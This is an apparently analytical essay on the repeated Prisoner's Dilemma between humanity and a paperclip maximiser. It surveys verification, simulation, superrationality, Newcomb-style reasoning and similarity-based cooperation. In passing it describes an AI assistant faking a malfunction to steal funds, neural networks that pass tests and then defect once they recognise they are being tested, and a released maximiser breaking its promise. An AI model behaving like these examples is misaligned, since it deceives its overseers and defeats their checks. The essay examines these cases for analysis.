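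Different values do not change the best reply to a strategy that the responder has verified. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma don't involve comparing one player's payoffs with the other's, so it doesn't matter whether a million lives are worth more than a paperclip. In a single round, only the order of each player's own payoffs matters. Over 100 rounds their sizes matter too, because the responder has to gain more from the cooperation it gets back than it loses by cooperating first, but both amounts depend only on its own payoffs. The paperclip maximiser can therefore consider only paperclips and still work out that it should cooperate for 99 rounds.

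The responder's confidence that the player will follow tit-for-tat depends partly on the player's values. If the maximiser knows that humans value human lives, it can see that they would save a million more people by defecting in round 100, and two million more by breaking off in round 99. A person playing another person has some reason to hope that the partner likes to return cooperation, since some experimental subjects did so even in a last round. A maximiser has less reason to hope that humans would like to return cooperation from a machine that would let them all die for a paperclip.

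Different values also make penalties less reliable. A deposit deters a breach only if the player cares enough about losing it. If humanity offered a billion paperclips as security, a paperclip maximiser that judged us by its own standards might mistake this for an enormous sacrifice.

### Different architectures

People often predict each other by asking what they would do in the other's place. This works less well the more their minds differ. The copy-only program is the extreme case, because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. FairBot and the simulating program can evaluate unfamiliar code if the proof or simulation is short enough.

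Unfamiliar programs may also fail to produce any move when they meet. Danielson wrote a program that approximates a constrained maximiser and cooperates with its own copy. It seems certain to get at least the mutual-defection payoff whenever it can complete its reasoning, but against some opponents it can't complete it.

Humanity is also, unlike a program, not a single agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individual people because they may have to deliberate in public before they act. A maximiser that could follow our debates might learn a lot about our intentions. But it would also learn that we could reopen the debate in round 97, and it would find no single decision process it could inspect to verify what we will do.

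More powerful tools can help with a difference in architecture, since they can find longer proofs and run faster simulations. They help less with a difference in values, because a responder that understands perfectly how a player works may only become more certain that the player wants to defect at the end of the game.

### How much an imperfect test is worth

A real test will pass some mimics and fail some genuine players. Let π be the responder's probability, before the test, that a player is genuine. Let a be the share of genuine players that pass, and b the share of mimics that pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a player who passes is genuine is

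πa / [πa + (1 − π)b].

Suppose the maximiser thinks that only one in a thousand players who claim to play tit-for-tat is genuine. It has a test that passes 90 per cent of genuine players and 5 per cent of mimics. Out of 100,000 players, 100 are genuine, and 90 of them pass. Of the 99,900 mimics, 4,995 pass. A player who passes therefore has a 90/5,085, or about 1.8 per cent, chance of being genuine.

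The test has made the player about 18 times as likely to be genuine, but that probability is still only 1.8 per cent, so the player is almost certainly a mimic. Whether 1.8 per cent is enough depends on what the responder wants to use it for. The last column of the table gives the highest pass rate among the other players at which the test would still be adequate for that purpose, assuming that 90 per cent of genuine players pass and the prior is 0.1 per cent.

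| Purpose | Probability of genuine tit-for-tat required | Highest pass rate for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Trying cooperation is better than constant defection, if the others always defect | 1% | 8.9% |
| The result of Kreps and colleagues guarantees some cooperation over 100 rounds | just over 8% | 1% |
| The responder cooperates in rounds 98 and 99 on the strength of the test alone | 50% | 0.09% |

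Repeating the test helps a great deal if the results are independent. The probability that a player is genuine rises from 1.8 per cent after one pass to about 24 per cent after two and about 85 per cent after three. But the 5 per cent of mimics who pass may be the ones who have worked out how to beat the test, and these will pass every time, while genuine players will still sometimes fail by accident. In that case, a second pass slightly lowers the probability, from 1.8 to 1.6 per cent.

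Mimics also have a strong incentive to learn to pass the test. A mimic that fools the responder until round 99 gets 200 points, while one recognised from the start gets 100. If mimics learn to pass 90 per cent of the time, as genuine players do, a pass carries no information and the probability stays at 0.1 per cent. A test that worked well on players who had never heard of it may therefore be useless once players know that the responder uses it to decide whom to trust.

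### Gauthier's condition for partly readable agents

Gauthier asked how readable people must be for constrained maximisation to be worthwhile. He called people "translucent" if others could judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) sets out the calculation, which concerns a single round.

The payoff is 1 for exploiting someone and 0 for being the victim. Mutual cooperation pays u″ and mutual defection u′, with u″ larger than u′. A share r of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, there is a probability q that it fails to recognise the other while the other recognises it, and it is exploited. In all other cases both players defect. The average payoffs are

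constrained maximiser: u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

straightforward maximiser: u′ + rq(1 − u′).

The constrained maximiser does better when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting a cooperator with the gain from cooperating. The second allows for the danger of meeting straightforward maximisers, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer. Dividing the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 by 3 puts them on Gauthier's scale, and the condition becomes

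p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, successful recognition must be more than 3 times as likely as exploitation. It must be more than 11 times as likely if one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, and more than 1,001 times as likely if one in a thousand is.

The noisy test leads to the same condition. Suppose a constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone who passes, and other constrained maximisers pass with probability a and straightforward maximisers with probability b. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating always loses a player 1 point, and the other's cooperation always gains it 2. Two constrained maximisers therefore expect 1 + 2a − a, or 1 + a, each. Against a straightforward maximiser, a constrained one expects 1 − b and the other 1 + 2b. Constrained maximisers therefore do better on average if a/b > 1 + 1/r, where r is their share of the population.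 With pass rates of 90 and 5 per cent, a/b is 18, so they do better if they make up more than about 6 per cent of the population.

This version includes a case that Gauthier left out, in which one constrained maximiser recognises another, but the second mistakes the first for an exploiter and defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, also adds accidental exploitation to the argument and examines which values the readability parameters can take. He still finds the argument defective. He says it can be read as covering only one actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. When two rational actors face each other and each chooses a disposition, both will choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions.

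The test with pass rates of 90 and 5 per cent can illustrate the difficulty, though the example is not Franssen's. If the other actor will be straightforward, being constrained brings 0.95 and being straightforward brings 1. If the other will be constrained, being constrained brings 1.9 and being straightforward brings 1.1. Each actor should therefore choose whatever it expects the other to choose. In Gauthier's formula, r comes from the existing population, but here nobody has a disposition yet, so r can only be each actor's guess about what the other will choose.

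Reading the other player accurately also matters more in a single round than in a long game. Cooperating with a constant defector loses one point in either case. But in the 100-round game, finding a tit-for-tat player gains 99 points over constant defection, so a responder can be wrong about most of the players it tries and still gain overall.

Gauthier also considered a drawback of being readable. He distinguished "broadly compliant" people, who accept any arrangement that is better for them than no cooperation, from "narrowly compliant" people, who accept only arrangements that are nearly fair and efficient. Others will offer very little to someone they recognise as broadly compliant. If a responder shows that it will accept any total above 100, the other player has reason to use the program that opens with 50 defections and leaves the responder with 101.

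### Signals that are hard to fake

A test is more useful if it examines something that mimics find hard to change. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) gives the example of a blush, which may expose a lie and embarrass the liar. But being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage where trust matters. In Frank's model, tastes develop because they help people commit to acts that will later seem unattractive. Cooperating in round 100 is one such act. The tastes that develop this way are very different from those economists usually assume.

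To be trustworthy, a signal has to be harder for mimics to produce than for genuine players, but it need not cost genuine players anything. Charging every player the same fee for the responder's trust wouldn't keep mimics out. Trust raises a genuine tit-for-tat player's total from 99 to 198 and a mimic's from 100 to 200. The mimic gains 100 and the genuine player 99, so a mimic would pay any fee that a genuine player would pay. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) uses examples from two standard models of animal signalling to show that animals can signal honestly at no cost even when their interests conflict.

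Frank's kind of signal depends on a shared architecture. People understand blushing because they blush themselves and have often seen others do it. A maximiser would first have to learn how often humans blush when they lie and when they tell the truth. If someone had designed its opponent, the designer could have added or removed the blush.

The fear of giving oneself away can also make people cooperate. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2014) describe a player who intends to cooperate but considers defecting. The player believes that the other player will cooperate with probability β, unless they notice a switch to defection, which they would do with probability α and answer by defecting. If cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other's by b, the player expects βb − c from cooperating and (1 − α)βb from defecting. Cooperation is at least as good when αβb ≥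 c. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, b is 2 and c is 1, so αβ must be at least ½.

This fear gives neither side a reason to cooperate in round 100 of the game with verified tit-for-tat. The tit-for-tat player faces a responder that will certainly defect, so β is 0. The responder faces a program that will copy the responder's 99th move even if it detects the coming defection, so the program cannot punish that defection and α is 0.

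Capraro and Halpern use the model to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where they play over computers and their facial expressions can't give them away. They suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the experiments, and mention studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people more generous and less likely to litter. So α measures how readable players think they are, which may be quite different from how readable they actually are. A maximiser that knew it was isolated would not overestimate its readability in this way.

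### Paying to simulate the other player

Reading another player usually takes time or money, so a responder has to decide whether it is worth it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn exactly what the other will do.

In the main example, Alice is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the assistant cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble could have told it to fake a malfunction and steal the whole $150,000. Alice has no way to check, so she keeps her money in the bank. Bobble then shares some of the source code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox and see what it does.

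In the equilibrium with simulation, Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time, and Alice checks five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. If Bobble were always honest, Alice would stop checking to save the $7,000, and Bobble would then have a reason to steal. Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. There is also still an equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without checking.

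A lower price for checking makes Bobble more honest but doesn't make Alice check more often. At $1,000, Bobble would defect only 1 per cent of the time, and Alice would still check five times out of six, because at that rate Bobble expects the same payoff from honesty as from theft. Above $20,000, checking would cost Alice more than she could expect to gain from the deal.

The end of the 100-round game works similarly. Suppose the player must submit either naive tit-for-tat or a mimic that plays tit-for-tat for 98 rounds and then defects twice. The responder can trust the player and cooperate through round 99, or guard against the mimic by defecting from round 98 on. It can also give up c points to simulate the program before play and then make its best reply. The responder's total comes first in each cell.

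| Responder's choice | Player submits tit-for-tat | Player submits the mimic |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 201, 198 | 197, 200 |
| Guard | 199, 196 | 199, 196 |
| Simulate | 201 − c, 198 | 199 − c, 196 |

If simulation is impossible, the responder guards, because a player that expected trust would submit the mimic. If each simulation reduces the responder's score by 0.2 points, there is an equilibrium in which the player submits the mimic 10 per cent of the time, and the responder simulates half the time and otherwise trusts. The responder's expected score is then 200.6 points instead of 199, and the player's is 198 instead of 196.

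The simulation is never worth more than 1 point to the responder here, because the two programs differ only in the last two rounds. Detecting a constant defector in advance is also worth little, because it reveals itself in round 1, when the responder loses only 1 point. Inspection is much more valuable against a player that claims to be running the program with 50 opening defections, because the responder could lose 51 points before finding out that the claim was false.

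Kovařík and colleagues prove that, except in some games with tied payoffs, simulation can make both players better off if it takes few enough resources and the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the simulated player. In other games, simulation can do harm. In one example, two people could start a profitable business together, and the second would keep her share in an account with a four-letter password. If the first could easily simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to join, so neither makes a profit.

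The ability to simulate another player can hurt the player who has it, even when simulation is free and voluntary. If one player can read the other, the other can commit to a demanding strategy, and the first may have to give in. The tit-for-tat player has this power when the responder can verify any program the tit-for-tat player chooses.

The 2023 paper assumes that a simulation also predicts the result of any random choice the program makes. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), the simulator learns only the probabilities. This limit would help the tit-for-tat player slightly, because the responder will cooperate in round 99 if the player returns the cooperation with a probability above ½. The player could return it just over half the time and defect otherwise, averaging almost 198.5 points instead of 198.

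A responder in this position has to estimate the probability that the other player will return its move. If it can only run the program and observe the results, it needs about 270 independent runs to distinguish a player that returns the move 55 per cent of the time from one that does so 45 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent chance of error either way.

The same paper points out that someone who wants others to trust their robot might make it easier to understand or pay part of the simulation cost. An offer to pay could signal that the player is genuine. In the example with two programs, a genuine tit-for-tat player facing a guarded responder gains 2 points if the responder simulates it, while the mimic gains nothing, so only the genuine player has a reason to pay unless the mimic can supply false code.

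### Reading a neural network

A neural network's developer can give the responder its weights, the large set of numbers that determines how the network responds, and the responder can run them. But the weights can be very hard to interpret. They are not written as rules such as "copy the last move", and proving what a large network will do may be infeasible.

In the 2025 experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, the best language models read about 85 per cent of ordinary programs correctly. If a responder could read a network's weights equally well, passing 85 per cent of genuine tit-for-tat players and 15 per cent of mimics, a pass would raise the probability that a player was genuine from 0.1 per cent to only about 0.6 per cent. Weights are probably harder to read than those programs, which were written in a language meant for people.

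A network's own account of its reasoning is easier to understand, but a mimic can write the same account. The Claude models in Affonso's 2026 experiment, for example, wrote statements about fairness. To use such statements as evidence that a network will cooperate, the responder would need to know how often a network that was going to defect would write them too.

Watching the network play seems more promising. A network that returned the responder's 99th move no more than half the time would have at most a 1 in 32 chance of returning it in all of five independent runs. Five such runs would therefore be fairly good evidence that cooperating in round 99 is worthwhile, provided the network behaves in the real game as it does in the test.

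Kovařík and colleagues note that simulation works only if the agent can't tell it from reality, and they expect this to become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable. A network that recognises tests can pass any number of them and still defect in the game. Even a network that isn't trying to deceive anyone may respond to small differences between the test and the game. Rewording a game can change a model's play, as it did in the bluffing experiment by Pechon-Elkins and Chun, so a responder would have to test the network with the same instructions it will have in the game.

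Kovařík and colleagues also warn that the other side could supply false source code or change the code after sharing it. If the other side is a neural network, the responder can check whether two files of weights match, but it also needs evidence that the file it examined is the one making the moves. A developer might replace a model with its successor mid-game without intending to cheat, but if the two played as differently as some of the models in Affonso's experiment, the responder's earlier tests would be useless.

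### When there is no access

Isolation prevents verification regardless of the players' values or architecture. In Yudkowsky's example, the maximiser is in another universe and sees only humanity's moves, so it has no code or facial expressions to examine. Better methods of interpretation would not help without such evidence.

In the model of paid simulation, isolation is equivalent to an unlimited price. Kovařík and colleagues prove that above a certain price nobody simulates, and the equilibria are the same as if simulation did not exist. In the Bayesian calculation, isolation leaves the record of moves as the only test. Mimics pass this test as often as genuine tit-for-tat players until near the end, so the maximiser's estimate stays at the prior until then.

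If the two sides had met before losing contact, the maximiser could use what it learned about humans then, but it could not be sure they had stayed the same since.

Two copies of the same program with the same goals would be just as isolated. Neither could inspect the other or confirm that it was still running the original code. But even without access, each could use its own reasoning as evidence of how the other reasons, provided the two are alike.

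## Choosing a move when nothing can be verified

Humanity and the paperclip maximiser see only each other's moves, so neither can verify the other's strategy. Each still has to choose a move in round 1.

### Defecting in every round

A classical game theorist defects in all 100 rounds, and the backward-induction argument for doing so is valid if both sides' rationality and the length of the game are common knowledge. Constant defection also guarantees saving at least 100 million lives whatever the maximiser does, while any plan that opens with cooperation may save only 99 million.

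But nobody has verified the common knowledge either. Isolation prevents humanity from showing that it plays tit-for-tat and the maximiser from showing that it is a classical game theorist. One commenter under the 2008 post described a game theory as a theory about how other agents think. The commenter argued that a theory in which they are all certain to think in one particular way must be wrong, though it may be good enough where small departures make little difference. In this game, a small departure from the assumed way of thinking can be worth almost 100 million lives.

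Yudkowsky thought it inconsistent to accept defection in a single round and then look for excuses to reject it in a game known to last 100 rounds. Several readers replied that the two conclusions need different assumptions. In a single round, defecting gains a point whatever the other player does, so a player doesn't need to consider the other's reasoning unless the two moves are somehow linked. Over 100 rounds, constant defection is best only if the other player's later moves don't depend on one's own. That reply seems right, but Yudkowsky also asked what happens if both sides are superintelligences and neither sees a realistic chance that the other is stupid. Arguments for cooperation that rely on doubt about the other player have little support in that case.

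### Opening with cooperation

When the other player's strategy is in doubt, there is a case for cooperating in round 1 because it risks little. A participant in *[SEQ RERUN] The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* considered a maximiser that either always defects or plays tit-for-tat until its last n moves and then defects. If humanity opens with cooperation and does not anticipate the final defections, it saves 99 million lives against the constant defector and 199 − n million against the tit-for-tat player. If humanity always defects, it saves 100 million and 102 million respectively. Cooperation therefore risks one million lives for a chance to save another 97 − n million, and it is the better choice when the probability of facing the tit-for-tat player is above 1/(98 − n). That threshold is about 1 per cent if the maximiser defects only in round 100, and about 2 per cent if it stops cooperating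 halfway through.

Humanity then has to assign a probability to the behaviour of an opponent unlike any it has met. One reader of *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* proposed choosing at random, since the only alternative seemed to be an endless regress of reasoning about the maximiser. But ignorance is a poor reason to choose at random, because in a single round a coin toss averages half a point less than defection, whatever the maximiser does.

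Giving every possible strategy for the 100 rounds the same probability doesn't favour cooperation either. Whatever moves both players have made, half of the strategies consistent with them cooperate next and half defect. Humanity therefore gains nothing later by cooperating now, so it should always defect. A prior favours cooperation only if it gives extra weight to strategies that respond to humanity's moves.

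There are some reasons to give strategies like tit-for-tat extra weight. Tit-for-tat is a short rule, although "always defect" is shorter. The maximiser also gains two paperclips whenever humanity cooperates, so if it is capable and unsure about humans, it has its own reason to find out whether they return cooperation. But humanity's estimate then depends on the maximiser's estimate of humanity, which is just as hard to determine.

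The minds that humans have observed are also a poor guide to how a maximiser will play, because it may not have evolved as humans did or learned from human writing as language models did. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky traces the human sense of fairness to ancestors who adapted to repeated dilemmas.

None of this gives a probability that the maximiser will respond, but constant defection beats opening with cooperation only if humanity is about 98 or 99 per cent sure that it won't. It is hard to see what could justify so much confidence about a mind that nobody has met.

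### What a first defection reveals

Suppose humanity cooperates in round 1 and the maximiser defects. The maximiser chose its move before seeing any of humanity's moves, so the defection doesn't show how it responds to cooperation. The defection rules out naive tit-for-tat and makes constant defection more likely. But a player that defects once and then copies its opponent would also defect in round 1, and this player scores one point more than naive tit-for-tat against a responder that has verified its strategy.

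The maximiser's move in round 2 is the first that can respond to humanity's play, and humanity can defect in that round while it waits to see the move. If the maximiser cooperates in round 2, it may well be copying humanity's cooperation in round 1. Humanity can then restore mutual cooperation by cooperating in round 3 and accepting one more defection. Humanity ends with 198 million lives against a player that defects once and then copies. If the maximiser defects again in round 2, humanity can keep defecting and end with 99 million.

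If humanity defects first against a player that defects once and then copies, both keep defecting, and humanity sees the same moves it would see from a constant defector. This gives humanity a reason to cooperate first that it doesn't have against naive tit-for-tat. A naive tit-for-tat player reveals itself in round 1 even if humanity defects, and humanity can then repair the damage. Opening with cooperation saves 98 million more lives than opening with defection if the other player is the copying player, and one million fewer if it is a constant defector. Cooperating first therefore breaks even if the chance of meeting the copying player is 1 in 99.

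Humanity should not keep cooperating through repeated defections, though. A commenter in 2008 asked whether this shows that a player wants to cooperate, or only that it will cooperate whatever happens. A maximiser that concludes the latter has no reason to stop defecting.

### Superrationality

Two superintelligences with no doubts about each other's competence might still cooperate if they reason alike. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this idea superrationality. Oesterheld explains in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that a player should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because this makes the opponent more likely to cooperate too.

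A commenter in the 2008 thread gave a version of the argument that assumes the maximiser is perfectly rational and humanity's final choice will be too. If only one move is rational, both will make it, so the outcome must be either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and both sides prefer mutual cooperation. Another commenter pointed out that identical deterministic algorithms with the same input must produce the same output, so two such players would cooperate 100 times. The argument doesn't depend on later rounds, so it applies to round 100 as much as to round 1.

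As with the psychological twin, a causal decision theorist can agree that the moves will match and still defect. On this view, defecting is the only rational move. Those who side with Hofstadter must still show that the maximiser is similar enough to humanity for its move to follow humanity's.

Oesterheld extends the idea to civilisations elsewhere in a very large universe or multiverse. If we take some of their inhabitants' values into account, they are more likely to do the same for us. Such an exchange requires partners who care about what happens far away. Yudkowsky's maximiser cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humans can offer it nothing beyond their moves in the game.

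### Newcomb's problem with humanity as the predictor

Yudkowsky wrote in the 2008 discussion that he would cooperate with the maximiser if he thought it would take one box in Newcomb's problem with him as the predictor. In the original version, the predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the other box, which holds $1,000. Yudkowsky's condition makes sense because a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma can have the same structure, as Steven Brams and David Lewis pointed out in the 1970s. Humanity's cooperation is worth two paperclips to the maximiser and corresponds to the million dollars. Defecting always gets the maximiser one more paperclip, which corresponds to the $1,000. If humanity cooperates only when it predicts that the maximiser will, then a maximiser that cooperates is in effect taking one box.

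In Newcomb's problem, however, taking one box has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. In the dilemma, the larger prize is only twice the smaller one, so humanity would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff. A maximiser that takes one box from a mediocre predictor might therefore still defect against humanity.

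One reader objected that the maximiser would have to think Yudkowsky omnipotent. The maximiser would only have to think him a fairly good judge of maximisers, but even that is a lot to expect of someone in another universe. Another reader asked whether Yudkowsky would take one box in Newcomb's problem if the maximiser were the predictor. The question matters because humanity gains by cooperating only if the maximiser's move depends on what humanity will do.

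A later commenter set out the sums for a single round. Let c be the probability that the maximiser is the conditional kind, which cooperates if and only if it expects humanity to cooperate. Otherwise it always defects. Let p be the probability that the conditional kind predicts humanity correctly. Humanity expects 2cp from cooperating and 1 + 2c − 2cp from defecting, so cooperating is better when

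p > ½ + 1/(4c).

If humanity is certain that it faces the conditional kind (c = 1), p must be above 75 per cent. If c is 0.6, p must be above about 92 per cent, and if c is 0.5 or less, even perfect prediction is not enough.

Yudkowsky said that his rule applied equally to every round, as long as the maximiser behaved as he expected. If it did not, he might well switch to tit-for-tat. He could therefore correct a misjudgement in the early rounds, but not in round 100.

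### Do lives and paperclips make it a different decision?

A commenter named Nesov denied that the two sides' choices were symmetrical. One side is playing for lives and the other for paperclips, and each makes its own decision. Nesov asked how anyone could recognise a symmetry between decisions that don't even have the same name. Another commenter replied that the two decision processes could have the same structure. The maximiser might think exactly as humans do, with paperclips in place of human values. This commenter admitted that the reply assumes one can separate an agent's values from the rest of its thinking.

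A later discussion on the same site made the test for symmetry more precise. Swapping the two players, and at the same time swapping their places in each other's goals, must leave the game unchanged. Yudkowsky's game passes because the table still has 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the same positions after humanity is swapped with the maximiser and lives are swapped with paperclips.

This shows that the game is symmetrical, but the players may still reason differently. As another 2008 commenter objected, humanity can't assume that the maximiser makes decisions the way humans do without knowing, for instance, that both came from the same program with different goals. Possible minds may have very little in common, even if they all want paperclips.

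A defender of the symmetry can answer that capable minds will converge if there is one correct decision theory. The evidence of convergence among language models is slight. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Opus 4.7, in which greater capability was correlated with attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. But language models have overlapping training data, so their agreement is little evidence of how a mind with a separate origin would reason.

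Convergence on the same theory might not be enough for cooperation. A participant in the later discussion imagined two people who each design an AI for a single round of the dilemma, with the source code hidden. Even if both AIs use the same correct theory, each designer has a reason to add an exception that makes their AI defect, because the other AI can't see it. The participant applied the same reasoning to a human-made AI that meets a paperclip maximiser from a long-lost alien race. Another participant asked whether each AI could guess what the other's designer would have built. The puzzle assumes that it can't, and humanity and the maximiser seem to be in the same position.

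### Cooperation based on a measure of similarity

The exception would be less attractive if the other player could detect it. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study players who can't read each other's code but learn one number that indicates how differently they decide. Each player submits a policy that chooses a move based on this number.

In the simplest example, a policy is a threshold, and it cooperates if the difference it observes is no larger than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two sides' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each side. If both sides submit a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, so neither observes a difference above 1 and both always cooperate.

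Suppose humanity lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap is then 0.1, so humanity defects when the error is above 0.8, which is 20 per cent of the time. The maximiser defects when the error is above 0.9, which is 10 per cent of the time. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, humanity gains 1 point from each of its own defections and loses 2 from each of the maximiser's. On average it gains 0.2 and loses 0.2, so it has no reason to lower the threshold, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it would gain 0.2 and lose 0.3. It is also an equilibrium for both sides always to defect.

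The paper's main result is that a suitable measure of difference can support any outcome in which each player gets at least its minimax payoff. Players can reach the same range of outcomes by reading each other's full code. For games like this one, Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the best equilibrium gives both sides equal payoffs if the measure treats them alike, rates copies as most similar and meets one further technical condition. That would rule out the very unequal agreements that fully readable programs allow.

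Different values don't prevent cooperation in this model, because the number measures how similarly the policies decide, not whether they have the same goals. The players do need credible information, which might come from a mediator or from knowing that both policies came from the same code base. If the number is always the same, it carries no information and the equilibria are exactly those of the original game, which for 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma means constant defection. Humanity and the maximiser don't have a mediator, a common code base or a number.

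Even players that receive a signal of their similarity may not learn to use it. When Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks against each other on a more complex dilemma, all 26 pairs that started from random settings ended at or close to mutual defection. When they first trained the networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. The average score was −2.77, where mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −5. A maximiser without comparable preliminary training might ignore similarity altogether.

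Some language models make the opposite mistake and rely too readily on a similarity score. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a score from 0 to 100 per cent before a single round of the dilemma. Six always defected at 0 per cent, became fully cooperative somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent but never at 100 per cent.

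A score of 70 per cent can support either move, depending on how a player who does not match the model's move is assumed to play. Most often, the models assumed that such a player would defect. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is then better when the score is above 50 per cent. In a few cases, they assumed that the player would do the opposite of their own move, which raises the threshold to 75 per cent.

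The researchers then told five of the models how the score was supposedly calculated. Only two treated scores based on coin tosses or die rolls as noise, and even those two sometimes cooperated when such a score was 100 per cent. Models that judged their own similarity to another model from its answers and explanations gave high ratings, even on a difficult exam where the two models' answers often differed. Humans who tried to imagine how the maximiser reasons could easily make the same mistake, because they would be comparing their own reasoning with something they had partly invented.

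### Soares on minds that humans cannot tell apart

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, argued in 2022 that using such a theory would not make a paperclip maximiser friendly to humans. The maximiser cooperates only if doing so brings more paperclips. It takes both boxes if the predictor fills the closed box without predicting anything, and it normally defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

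Soares considers humans who have a paperclip maximiser locked in a box and may release it in return for a promise of half the reachable universe. They understand some of its code, put the chance that it will keep its promise at 50 per cent, and decide that an expected quarter of the universe is good enough. But many maximisers that would never keep the promise look the same to them, and they would release those too. Once released, the maximiser gets twice as many paperclips by breaking its promise as by keeping it.

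Soares argues that it may not be enough for the humans to be better than chance at telling good minds from bad ones in general, because they could still give the same verdict on this particular maximiser whether or not it would pay. Its choice would then have no effect on theirs, so it would have no reason to pay. Trying to make itself easy to understand wouldn't help, because a maximiser that meant to cheat would have an even stronger reason to seem easy to understand.

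Soares describes a world in which the maximiser would cooperate even with the rock. Suppose 10 per cent of the players it meets are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with those who cooperate both with them and with rocks. With the payoffs used here, cooperating with everyone earns 2 points per meeting. Defecting against everyone earns 3 from the rocks and 1 from the rest, or 1.2 on average. The maximiser would therefore cooperate with the rocks so that the other players cooperate with it. Soares doubts that the real universe is like this, and Yudkowsky's maximiser has no other partners in the game.

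Soares's argument is weaker in the early rounds of a repeated game. Humanity can base its next move on the maximiser's last one without knowing what kind of mind it faces, and the maximiser can see this happening. The argument applies in full in round 100, where humanity would have to respond to a move it hasn't yet seen.

### The recommended moves compared

| Approach | Round 1 | Round 50 | Round 99 | Round 100 | Assumption |
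|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical game theory | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Both sides' rationality and the length of the game are common knowledge |
| Probabilistic | Cooperate | Cooperate if the maximiser has been doing so | Cooperate only if the maximiser will probably return it in round 100 | Defect | There is at least a 1 or 2 per cent chance that the maximiser responds to humanity's moves |
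| Superrationality | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | The maximiser reasons as humanity does |
| Yudkowsky's condition | Cooperate | Cooperate, or tit-for-tat if the maximiser has not behaved as expected | As in round 50 | As in round 50 | The maximiser would take one box with humanity as the predictor, and humanity can tell |
| Similarity model of Oesterheld and colleagues, with no signal | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | The two sides are in equilibrium and learn nothing about how similar they are |

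Defecting in every round can be a much worse mistake than choosing the wrong move in round 100. If the maximiser plays naive tit-for-tat, constant defection saves 99 million fewer lives than the best reply. In round 100, humanity saves one million people instead of two million if it defects against a maximiser whose move would have matched its own, and it also loses one million if it cooperates with a maximiser whose move does not depend on its own.

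Humanity would learn little about how to play round 100 from ninety-nine rounds of mutual cooperation, because a superrational player would have made the same moves as one that plans to defect in the last round. At these payoffs, humanity should cooperate in round 100 only if it thinks the maximiser is more likely than not to reason so similarly that it will make the same move as humanity, whichever move that is.
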